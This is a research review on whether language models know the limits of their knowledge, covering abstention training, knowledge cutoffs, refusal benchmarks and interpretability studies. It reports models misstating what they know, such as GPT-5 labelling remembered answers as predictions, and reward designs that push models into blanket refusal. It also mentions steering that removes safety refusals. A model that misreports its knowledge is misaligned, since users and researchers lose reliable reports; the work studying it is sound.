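Kang and colleagues used PPO to train a model in two settings, both of which gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining earned −3, guessing was never worse than declining, and the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When declining earned 0, answering was better only if the chance of being correct exceeded 0.6, and the model increasingly abstained instead. Since both settings used the same algorithm, the result doesn't support a general claim that reinforcement learning makes models either more honest or more inclined to guess.

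In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied this reward more finely. They trained two small chat models on questions from medical entrance exams, giving 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each cell in the last two columns shows the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Qwen3 4B | Granite 3.3 2B |
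|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Before this training, when it could not abstain, Qwen answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. Training with the highest reward for abstaining cut wrong answers by about two-thirds, but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. Declining 41% of questions at random would have left about 40% right and 19% wrong. Qwen did better than that, so it was using some signal of its own reliability, though an imperfect one. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences between the rows are unreliable.

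Granite, the smaller model, abstained on every question at the same reward, probably because always abstaining earned more than always answering. It originally got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering all of them would earn an average of −0.06, while abstaining on all of them would earn 0.3. For Qwen, answering everything earned 0.35, so there was nothing to gain from always abstaining. A reward for "I don't know" can therefore train a model to say it constantly, regardless of what it knows.

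Training also failed when the model almost never abstained to begin with. On open-ended maths problems, Granite declined to answer just 0.03% of the time, despite being prompted to answer only if certain. After reinforcement learning it never declined, because there had been almost no abstentions to reward.

Jha and colleagues worked around this by first fine-tuning Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, the model declined 39% of the maths problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Without the fine-tuning, it never declined, and got 66% right and 34% wrong. The fine-tuning therefore reduced wrong answers by only 8 percentage points, while reducing correct answers by 31.

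Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to prevent excessive caution by penalising it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of questions, about 30% of which could not be answered from the information given, such as one that asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. On these unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

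The trained model became much better at declining unanswerable questions while still performing well on answerable ones. Liang and colleagues report that it was competitive with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions. But the reward teaches a narrower skill than admitting ignorance. If the model correctly identifies a question as answerable but can't work out the answer, it loses a point for saying "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong guess, so guessing is always the better choice.

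## Knowing when the training data ends

ChatGPT refused questions about events after mid-2021, which Fu and colleagues took in December 2022 as a sign that it recognised the limits of its knowledge. But a model can refuse such questions without any sense of what it knows, as long as it has a cutoff date and some way to tell whether an event came later.

The cutoff date a model gives could come from the system prompt or from tuning examples that repeat it. A model could also decline to answer without using a date, because the event is unfamiliar or because the question sounds like it is about something recent. Researchers can test these explanations by changing one factor at a time, since each predicts a different result.

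| Possible source | Test | Result if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Change or remove that date | Refusals start at the new date, or stop |
| Date in the tuning examples | Tune again with every year shifted | The date the model gives shifts by the same amount |
| Unfamiliar events | Compare famous and obscure events from the same month | The model declines more of the obscure ones, whatever the month |
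| Wording that sounds recent | Attach a recent date to an old event | The model declines a question it could otherwise answer |

Several of these may work together. A question about the 2022 World Cup includes the date, but a question about a newly released song may not, so the model has to detect that the title is unfamiliar. The unknown-entity feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 could help it do so.

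### The instructions given to early ChatGPT

There is fairly good evidence that early ChatGPT had a date in its system prompt. *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* (Rickard, 2023) reproduces an example that OpenAI published when it opened the model to developers in March 2023. The system message identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff as 1 September 2021 and the current date as 1 March 2023. In *Different results*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user gives a very similar prompt for the ChatGPT app. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT described such a prompt on 5 December 2022, five days after launch, though a model's description of its own instructions isn't confirmation from OpenAI.

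The model's context therefore probably included the cutoff date when it declined questions about later events. The tuning examples may also have contributed, since the trainers who wrote ChatGPT's example conversations could have included refusals that mentioned the date. OpenAI has not published those conversations.

According to OpenAI's documentation, its open gpt-oss models were trained on a conversation format whose system message can include the knowledge cutoff. A model trained this way can learn to use whatever date appears there.

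In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the same model correctly answered that they met on 15 November in San Francisco. Paleka and colleagues caution that it may have guessed, because in October the press was already discussing a visit. Either way, the denial depended on the prompt, since the weights had not changed.

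### Why pretraining does not give a clear date

Pretraining shows a model a vast number of documents, usually without indicating which are the latest. People also keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before the data ends are covered by much less text than they eventually will be, and older years dominate. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) counted phrases such as "In 2008" in samples of OLMo 2's training data, which ends in December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second.

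Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, showed that a model's knowledge can also end at different times for different sources. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted them. Their measure was perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to each token given those before it. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Cheng and colleagues took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

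| Models | Date of the Wikipedia copy in the training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

RedPajama's developers included a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were older versions. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose recent collections still contain many old pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The models in the first row avoided the problem because their training data, the Pile, repeated its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained without those repeats, the effective cutoff moved earlier.

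The pattern was different for news articles. Perplexity on *New York Times* articles rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data ended. News articles accumulate over time, whereas a new version of a Wikipedia page replaces the old one. A model could therefore know about a recent event from the news and still give an outdated version of an encyclopaedia entry.

The month with the lowest perplexity is the one a model matches best, which may be long before the latest event in its training data. When van Adrichem and colleagues used this method to estimate the end of the training data for 13 base models, their estimates were off by an average of 2.7 years. The estimates for the two OLMo 2 models were more than five years too early.

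### How tuning teaches a model to state the year

A base model does contain information about roughly when its data ends, in its use of verb tenses. To find it, van Adrichem and colleagues gave models unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the next word. They took the model's current year to be the first year for which

P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

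Across the 13 base models, this estimate was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. But when asked directly for the current year, the base versions of OLMo 2 gave dates that were much too early and varied between prompts. The table shows the average and standard deviation over ten prompts. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its answer.

| OLMo 2 version | Stated current year | Confidence |
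|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, after pretraining | 2011 ± 15.0 | 6.1% |
| 1 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning | 2023 ± 0.0 | 60.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, after pretraining | 2016 ± 3.8 | 5.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning | 2023 ± 0.0 | 52.5% |

Later stages, including preference training, hardly changed the stated year. The base models received unfinished sentences while the tuned models received instructions, so the difference in prompts could explain part of the improvement.

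A second experiment avoids that problem by comparing only tuned models. Starting from the smaller base model, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the supervised tuning with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, which excluded all years, the model consistently answered 2021, with 19% confidence. Learning to follow instructions was enough to make its answer consistent but not correct. When they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted too. With 200 years added, it gave the current year as 2223. Across eight such shifts, its answer was always within a year of the target.

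The year implied by the tenses matched the target year in only one of the eight models. The model that gave the year as 2223 still used tenses that implied 2022. Changing the system prompt had a similar effect. One version tuned with the current year in its prompt stated the given year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its tenses matched for only 1.7%. When the researchers edited the weights to change the tenses instead, the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

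These results show that pretraining teaches a model when to write about a year in the past tense, while supervised examples and the prompt largely determine the year it states. A model can therefore learn to state a date from examples without connecting it to what it learned in pretraining. The experiments concern the current year rather than the end of the training data, and they don't test refusals.

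### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

A developer usually publishes a cutoff for its model, and the model gives one when asked. Either can differ from the date when the model's knowledge of events declines. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) compared all three dates in *LLMLagBench*, using 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, such as the date an actor died. They chose events that nobody could reliably have predicted, and told the models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2. They then used software to look for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

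| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Measured cutoff | Share declined after the last measured date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 version) | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021 and April 2022 | 54% |
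| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Llama 3.1 8B gives the training cutoff its developer states, which is nine months after its knowledge drops off. If it had inferred the date from events in its training data, the date should be earlier. The date more likely came from tuning or a prompt. The larger Llama has the same stated cutoff, but its knowledge drops off later, so the measured date also depends on how much a model retained.

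gpt-oss-120b gives its cutoff as September 2021, nearly three years before the one its developer states, so its answer is a poor guide to what it knows. Early ChatGPT's prompt contained the same date, and OpenChat 3.5, a model from another developer, also gives it. gpt-oss-120b and OpenChat may have learned the answer from copies of ChatGPT's conversations, which were common on the web by the time they were trained. Pęzik and colleagues instead suggest cautious tuning or poor self-assessment as the cause.

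A model that reports a training cutoff doesn't necessarily decline questions about later events. The two Gemma models report the same cutoff, but the larger one declined 46% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, and the smaller one only 13%.

The measured dates are uncertain too. A model that declines a question scores nothing even if it knows the answer, so a refusal rule can look like a gap in knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues report refusal rates to help identify such cases. They also suggest that a model with two measured dates may have learned from older and newer data in separate stages. But models from nine developers have a break on 19 or 26 February 2023. Their training schedules seem unlikely to have coincided, so the questions may have become harder at that point, or the web data the models share may have changed.

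*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American finance, covering January 2023 to September 2026. To check whether the questions changed in difficulty over time, the researchers also gave them to older models that knew little about the period. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and flattens at a low level. They used the first month at the low level as the model's knowledge boundary. For Claude Haiku 5.5, accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached the low level in June 2026, a gradual decline, as one would expect if the training data had thin coverage of the last months.

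A stated cutoff can also be too early. OpenAI gives 16 February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the measured boundary was June. Paleka and colleagues point out that a developer's date may refer only to pretraining, while data collected for later training contains some newer information. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for all its training data. Li and colleagues estimated February 2025, although their estimate varied by several months when they resampled the questions.

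### What models know and what they claim to know

Forcing a model to choose an answer shows what it knows even when it would rather decline. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, did this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026. It contains 1,353 economic figures, such as monthly inflation, 540 month-end share prices and 333 outcomes of Federal Reserve interest-rate policy. Each fact produces four separate prompts:

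- A value question asks the model to choose the correct value, for example whether inflation in June 2023 was 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4%.
- A recall question offers each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess.
- A prediction question asks the model to predict the value, and again pairs each option with a claim of knowing or not knowing the outcome.
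- A dated prediction question adds an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month.

Qian and colleagues removed facts that a model could get right without remembering them. Choosing the option closest to the previous month's value would answer 47% of the numerical questions correctly, so they measured knowledge on the other 1,007. Interest rates stayed the same in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy separately over rises, cuts and unchanged rates. Always choosing "unchanged" then scores one-third. With four options for each number and three for each policy outcome, chance accuracy on the remaining 1,340 facts is

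(1,007 · 1/4 + 333 · 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The table compares accuracy on the value questions with the models' claims on the recall questions.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
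| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5, for example, denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but chose the right figure, $55.51. It chose correctly for 61% of the facts it denied knowing, compared with 27% expected by chance. If it knew some of these facts and guessed the rest at chance, it knew about 47% of them, so guessing can't explain most of its success. The two Qwen models had the opposite problem, claiming to know about 70% of the facts although their accuracy was not far above chance.

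The gap between GPT-5's 76% accuracy and the 38% of facts it claimed to know is somewhat exaggerated, because the 38% covers all 2,226 facts and the 76% covers only the controlled ones. Qian and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. It may also say "I know" only when it is almost certain. A model with that standard would be right about 95% of the time when it claims knowledge, and could still often recognise the correct value among four options when it doesn't.

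To find where each model's knowledge ended, Qian and colleagues used the threshold

T = C + (B − C) / 2

where C is chance accuracy and B is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. The measured cutoff is the last quarter in which average accuracy over two quarters stays above T. They dated the end of a model's claims similarly, as the last quarter in which it claims knowledge at more than half its 2015–2020 rate.

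GPT-5's knowledge and its claims to know both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. It denied knowing every controlled fact after that point. It also denied knowing 46% of the earlier facts, yet answered 75% of these correctly. Its denials therefore matched the end of its knowledge much better than they matched the gaps in its knowledge of older facts. A rule based on dates could produce this pattern, but so could a sense that later events are unfamiliar.

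Llama 3.3 70B gives stronger evidence that claims of knowledge can follow a learned date. Its accuracy dropped to near chance for facts after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims of knowledge continued for facts up to early 2023, closer to its stated cutoff of December 2023. The gap between accuracy and claims was still six or seven quarters when Qian and colleagues changed the threshold. For GPT-4o, the same change widened the gap from one quarter to six, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. LLMLagBench dated the last drop in the same Llama model's knowledge of news to September 2023, more than two years after FinDendro's estimate. A model may retain the main events of a year but not its monthly exchange rates, so a measured cutoff applies only to the kind of fact tested.

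How often the models claimed to know a fact also depended on the type of fact. GPT-5 chose the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of share prices. On Federal Reserve policy, the models' claims were much closer to their accuracy. Tuning may have taught GPT-5 to be cautious about exact figures, but Qian and colleagues did not compare any of the models with its base version, so their results don't show which stage of training caused the mismatch between knowledge and claims.

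### Telling a model to answer from the past

Researchers who test financial forecasting often ask a model to "predict" something that has already happened, and tell it to ignore anything after a certain date. FinDendro's dated prediction questions test whether this works. Adding a past date cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3 70B's claims fell from 63% to zero, with accuracy unchanged at 41%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%, but its accuracy hardly changed either.

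For facts before its measured cutoff, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. For facts after the cutoff, its accuracy was 39%. A researcher who trusted these labels in a forecasting test could mistake much of the model's memory for forecasting skill.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, created three sets of questions to test whether a prompt can simulate an earlier cutoff. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, used the same questions to compare instructions. The hardest set covers indirect consequences of later events. One such question might be whether, from the standpoint of 2019, a festival planned for the summer of 2020 would go ahead. A model may draw on its knowledge of the pandemic and answer no without mentioning it.

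When told only to ignore later knowledge, GPT-4o gave the answer appropriate to the earlier date 50.5% of the time. Telling it to think step by step reduced this to 25.1%, possibly because reasoning about the question brought up later events. When it first had to restate its supposed cutoff in a short sentence, the figure rose to 64.6%.

Asai and colleagues also asked the model whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, after telling it that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The correct answer was always "no". Llama 3.3 70B gave that answer 72% of the time with the plain instruction, and 89.5% of the time when it also had to restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. A model that became more inclined to say "no" would have improved just as much, so the test can't show whether the later knowledge had stopped influencing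 the model.

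## Whether refusals show that a model knows its own limits

A model can decline the right questions, as ChatGPT seemed to in 2022, by applying a learned cutoff date or because a question sounds obscure. Whether that counts as self-knowledge depends on which of two main definitions is used.

On the reliability reading, a model knows its limits if it declines the questions it would get wrong and answers those it would get right, however it tells them apart. The best argument for this reading is that this is what users need. A patient wants a doctor who refers the cases she can't treat, and has no reason to care whether the doctor recognises them by introspection or by remembering which cases went badly before. People also judge their own knowledge partly from outward cues, such as how obscure a topic sounds, so it would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard.

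On the privileged-access reading, the model must also use information about itself that an outside observer reading the same question lacks. Anyone can predict that a language model is more likely to know the capital of France than the mayor of a small Bolivian town in 1911. A model that declines to name the mayor may be responding only to the question's difficulty, which is a fact about the question. Suppose the model has learned the town's history. It will answer if it has access to its own knowledge, but will still decline if it goes by the question's obscurity.

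Four tests help to decide between these readings:

- Tracking: the model declines more often when its answer would be wrong.
- Wording: surface features of the question don't predict the refusals equally well.
- Causation: the refusals depend on an internal state that varies with whether the model would be right.
- Transfer: the refusals carry over to topics absent from the tuning data.

The reliability reading requires tracking and transfer, while the privileged-access reading requires all four. Tracking can be written as

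T = P( declines | would be wrong ) − P( declines | would be right )

This score is 0 for a model that declines at random and 1 for a perfect one. To calculate it, researchers must make the model attempt the questions it declined. Most benchmarks instead use questions that nobody could answer, so they measure something slightly different.

### How well refusals match what models can answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Others contain false premises or have no agreed answer. The share of unanswerable questions that models declined ranged from nearly all on one dataset to almost none on a medical one. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally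 well on average.

Other work suggests that models that complete tasks well aren't necessarily good at declining them when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the model should carry out one and hold back on the other. A model had to get both tasks right for the pair to count, so one that always acts scores 0% and a random policy scores at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and models' scores were largely independent of how well they completed ordinary tasks.

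Kirichenko and colleagues also compared abstention in the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the successive stages of Tülu 3. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO made the model decline more unanswerable questions of most kinds, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, partly reversed this. On questions with missing context, the tuned models did worse than the base model, with a sharp drop at the supervised stage, perhaps because the tuning data contained few such questions. Tuning seems to have taught the model to decline particular kinds of question.

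Refusals of unanswerable questions still reveal little about whether a model knows its own limits, because the question itself is flawed. The benchmark in *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes ordinary questions with 240 that have no supported answer, most of them about invented people, places or connections. The last column below covers all replies that were neither correct nor refusals, so it may include a few unusable ones.

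| Model | Unsupported questions declined | Ordinary questions declined | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Ordinary questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94% | 4% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 92% | 6% | 48% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 0.1% | 41% | 58% |

Qwen3.5 9B had the best overall score, but it was much better at spotting unsupported questions than gaps in its own knowledge. It declined at most about 11% of the ordinary questions it couldn't answer, assuming it would have got every one it declined wrong. On the same assumption, the limit for Qwen3 8B is 55%, but that model may have declined many questions it could have answered.

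Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, asked 18 models to say why they were declining. A model could reply "Data Uncertain" if the question was flawed or "Model Uncertain" if the question was sound but beyond its ability. The score for each reply is

F1 = 2 · P · R / ( P + R ),  with P = R / ( R + W )

R is the share of the appropriate questions that received that reply, and W is the share of the other questions that received it by mistake.

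| Model | Factual: flawed questions | Factual: own limits | Maths: flawed questions | Maths: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, instruct version | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

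On factual questions, every model in the table was better at identifying flawed questions than at recognising its own limits. The scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that gave the same reply to every question would have R = W = 1 and score 66.7. A model that distinguishes the two groups fairly well can get about the same score. Declining a solvable problem also counts as recognising a limit, so the scores don't penalise needless caution.

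These results only partly support the reliability reading. Some models very reliably decline invented or incomplete questions, but their refusals correspond much less closely to the questions they would get wrong.

### Why reasoning models abstain less

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason at length before answering were, on average, 24% worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions than the instruction-tuned models their developers had started from. They were also worse on maths problems with missing information, although maths was a focus of their training. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

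Later tests gave similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six pairs of reasoning and instruct models and found the reasoning versions worse at abstaining. The instruct models as a group did better on questions they should decline than on questions they should answer. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, GPT 5.4 declined fewer impossible or ambiguous instructions as its reasoning effort increased. The thinking version of Qwen3 235B never correctly attributed a failure on a maths problem to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training strengthens the expectation that every problem has a solution.

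The models may still detect the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but don't express this by abstaining. The effect also seems to depend on what developers reward. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning* reports that a reward for efficient reasoning improved abstention, and Ren and colleagues made models better at recognising uncertainty by rewarding them for it, without reducing accuracy.

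### How much the wording gives away

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured how well a question's wording predicts whether it has an answer. SelfAware, a common benchmark, combines ordinary factual questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. A simple classifier based only on which words a question contained separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Classifiers based on the internal activity of five chat models reached 0.97 to 0.99. Most of what looks like an internal sense of answerability on this benchmark could therefore come from vocabulary.

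To control for this, Wagner asked the same factual questions about real and invented countries, so that only the name differed. A classifier trained on Gemma 2 2B's internal activity for SelfAware questions scored 0.76 on the country questions, and one trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Gemma's activity therefore carries some information about whether a question is answerable that doesn't depend on either set's vocabulary. This is still weak support for privileged access, because anyone with a list of countries could make the same distinction.

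A harder test used real questions from Reddit, and about half of those in Wagner's sample contained a false assumption. Wording alone gave an AUROC of 0.59, while internal activity gave 0.69 to 0.78. The internal signal was weaker than on SelfAware, but wording explained less of it.

The models made little use of this signal. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly challenged a false assumption. When Wagner told it to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the flawed questions but also 57% of the sound ones. When Wagner gave the instruction only for questions that the internal classifier marked as suspicious, it challenged 42% of the flawed questions and 14% of the sound ones. The instruction made the model object more often, but much of the ability to distinguish flawed questions from sound ones came from the classifier.

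Question wording is an even larger problem in Know2Guess. A classifier given only the text separated the unsupported questions from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.98, helped by words such as "observatory" and "composer". Meng and colleagues therefore do not treat a high abstention rate as proof of self-knowledge.

However, the classifier's success shows only that a shortcut exists, not that the chat models use it. The classifier had learned from other questions in the same benchmark, while the chat models had probably never seen the benchmark's templates. Both studies also used wording to predict whether a question was answerable. The wording test requires predicting the refusals themselves, so a classifier would have to be trained on each model's own replies.

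### Whether an internal signal causes the refusals

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. The forum post *Abstention geometry: knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on the SelfAware question set. A classifier reading the model's internal activity identified unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, but the model declined only 24.4% of them, compared with 27.4% of the answerable ones. On average, the internal signal of unanswerability was slightly stronger for the unanswerable questions the model answered than for those it declined, so this signal doesn't seem to drive its refusals.

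The post counts every refusal of an answerable question as excessive, which is too harsh. Llama correctly answered only 42% of the answerable questions in Wagner's sample, so it may have been right to decline many of them.

Wagner's results also suggest that this signal tracks whether a question has an answer more than whether the model knows it. In Gemma 2 2B, the average answerability reading was 0.90 for questions the model got right, 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong, and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. A separate classifier trained to predict correct answers from internal activity had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64 in the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger ones. The signal this classifier picks up is a better candidate for self-knowledge, but Wagner didn't test whether changing it changes refusals.

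Steering experiments add or subtract a direction in a model's activity to test whether it causes a behaviour. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found directions for three reasons to decline a question: ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety. For each reason, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one slot, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. Adding each direction made Qwen3 4B decline more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

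The three directions were only weakly similar. At the layers with the strongest effects, the cosine similarity was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and safety, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. But steering along the missing-knowledge or safety direction altered all three kinds of abstention, while steering along the ambiguity direction affected abstention over missing knowledge but not over safety. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, the model stopped hesitating over an unfamiliar film character and made up an actress who had played her.

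Other studies disagree about how much these mechanisms overlap. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan) found an average cosine similarity of 0.05 between the safety and missing-knowledge directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, but the model still declined questions it lacked the knowledge to answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models.

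Part of this disagreement comes from the methods. Son and colleagues reported the cosine similarity between the two directions at the layer where it was highest, while Aaliyan averaged it over all layers. Son and colleagues also used closely matched prompts, such as requests for the phone numbers of an invented person and a real one, and kept only those that all six models handled as intended. The refusals in these clear cases may have more in common than ordinary refusals do.

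The results fit a model that has separate reasons for declining but partly shared mechanisms for withholding an answer. Similarly, Son and colleagues propose that a common mechanism commits the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused.

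Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, show why a direction in a model's activations that causes refusals need not represent ignorance. They extracted a direction common to questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises, then added it while models answered trivia. Asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, Llama 3.1 8B replied that there was no record of any such person. The steering made the model express ignorance about a question it could attempt, and it also made models hold back in open-ended conversation. Subtracting the direction weakened safety refusals too.

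These experiments show that certain internal states cause models to decline to answer, but not that the states vary with whether the model would be right, because the researchers found them by comparing real things with invented ones, or sound questions with flawed ones. The entity-recognition features in Gemma 2 come closer to tracking whether the model would be right, since they separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't.

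### Whether refusals carry over to new topics

Ren and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of transfer. They trained two Qwen3 models only on rewritten maths problems, rewarding them for identifying the source of their uncertainty, and the models also improved on factual questions. A topic-specific rule wouldn't produce this result, though a general tendency to decline more often might explain part of it.

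The direction that Lim and colleagues found also had an effect outside the data they extracted it from. Adding it made models decline 88% to 93% of trivia questions they had previously attempted. This shows that the mechanism for declining is general, but not that it switches on at the right times.

The tendency to decline seems to transfer to new kinds of question more readily than the right threshold for declining. Tülu 3's tuning improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question but made it worse where context was missing. A version of Llama 3 8B that had learned from trivia when to say "I don't know" was too cautious on questions from a search engine.

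### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Wording controls can't establish privileged access, because an outside observer may know much more than the words of a question. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a second model as the observer. It defines a model, M1, as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, M2, with access to M1's training data, does not.

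Researchers tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they showed a model an unfinished number sequence and asked whether its next number would be even or odd, without letting it write the number first. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new datasets. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

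In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took a model that could predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it to behave differently, without telling it about the change. Its predictions followed the new behaviour. This fits the privileged-access reading, since a model relying on remembered descriptions of itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

A sceptic can reply that M1 has an unfair advantage, because it may predict whether its next number will be even by computing the number as usual and then checking. Binder and colleagues suggest this mechanism, which they call self-simulation, and it still meets their definition because M2 can't run M1's computation. But this is a modest kind of self-knowledge, since it doesn't require the model to know in general what it can and can't do.

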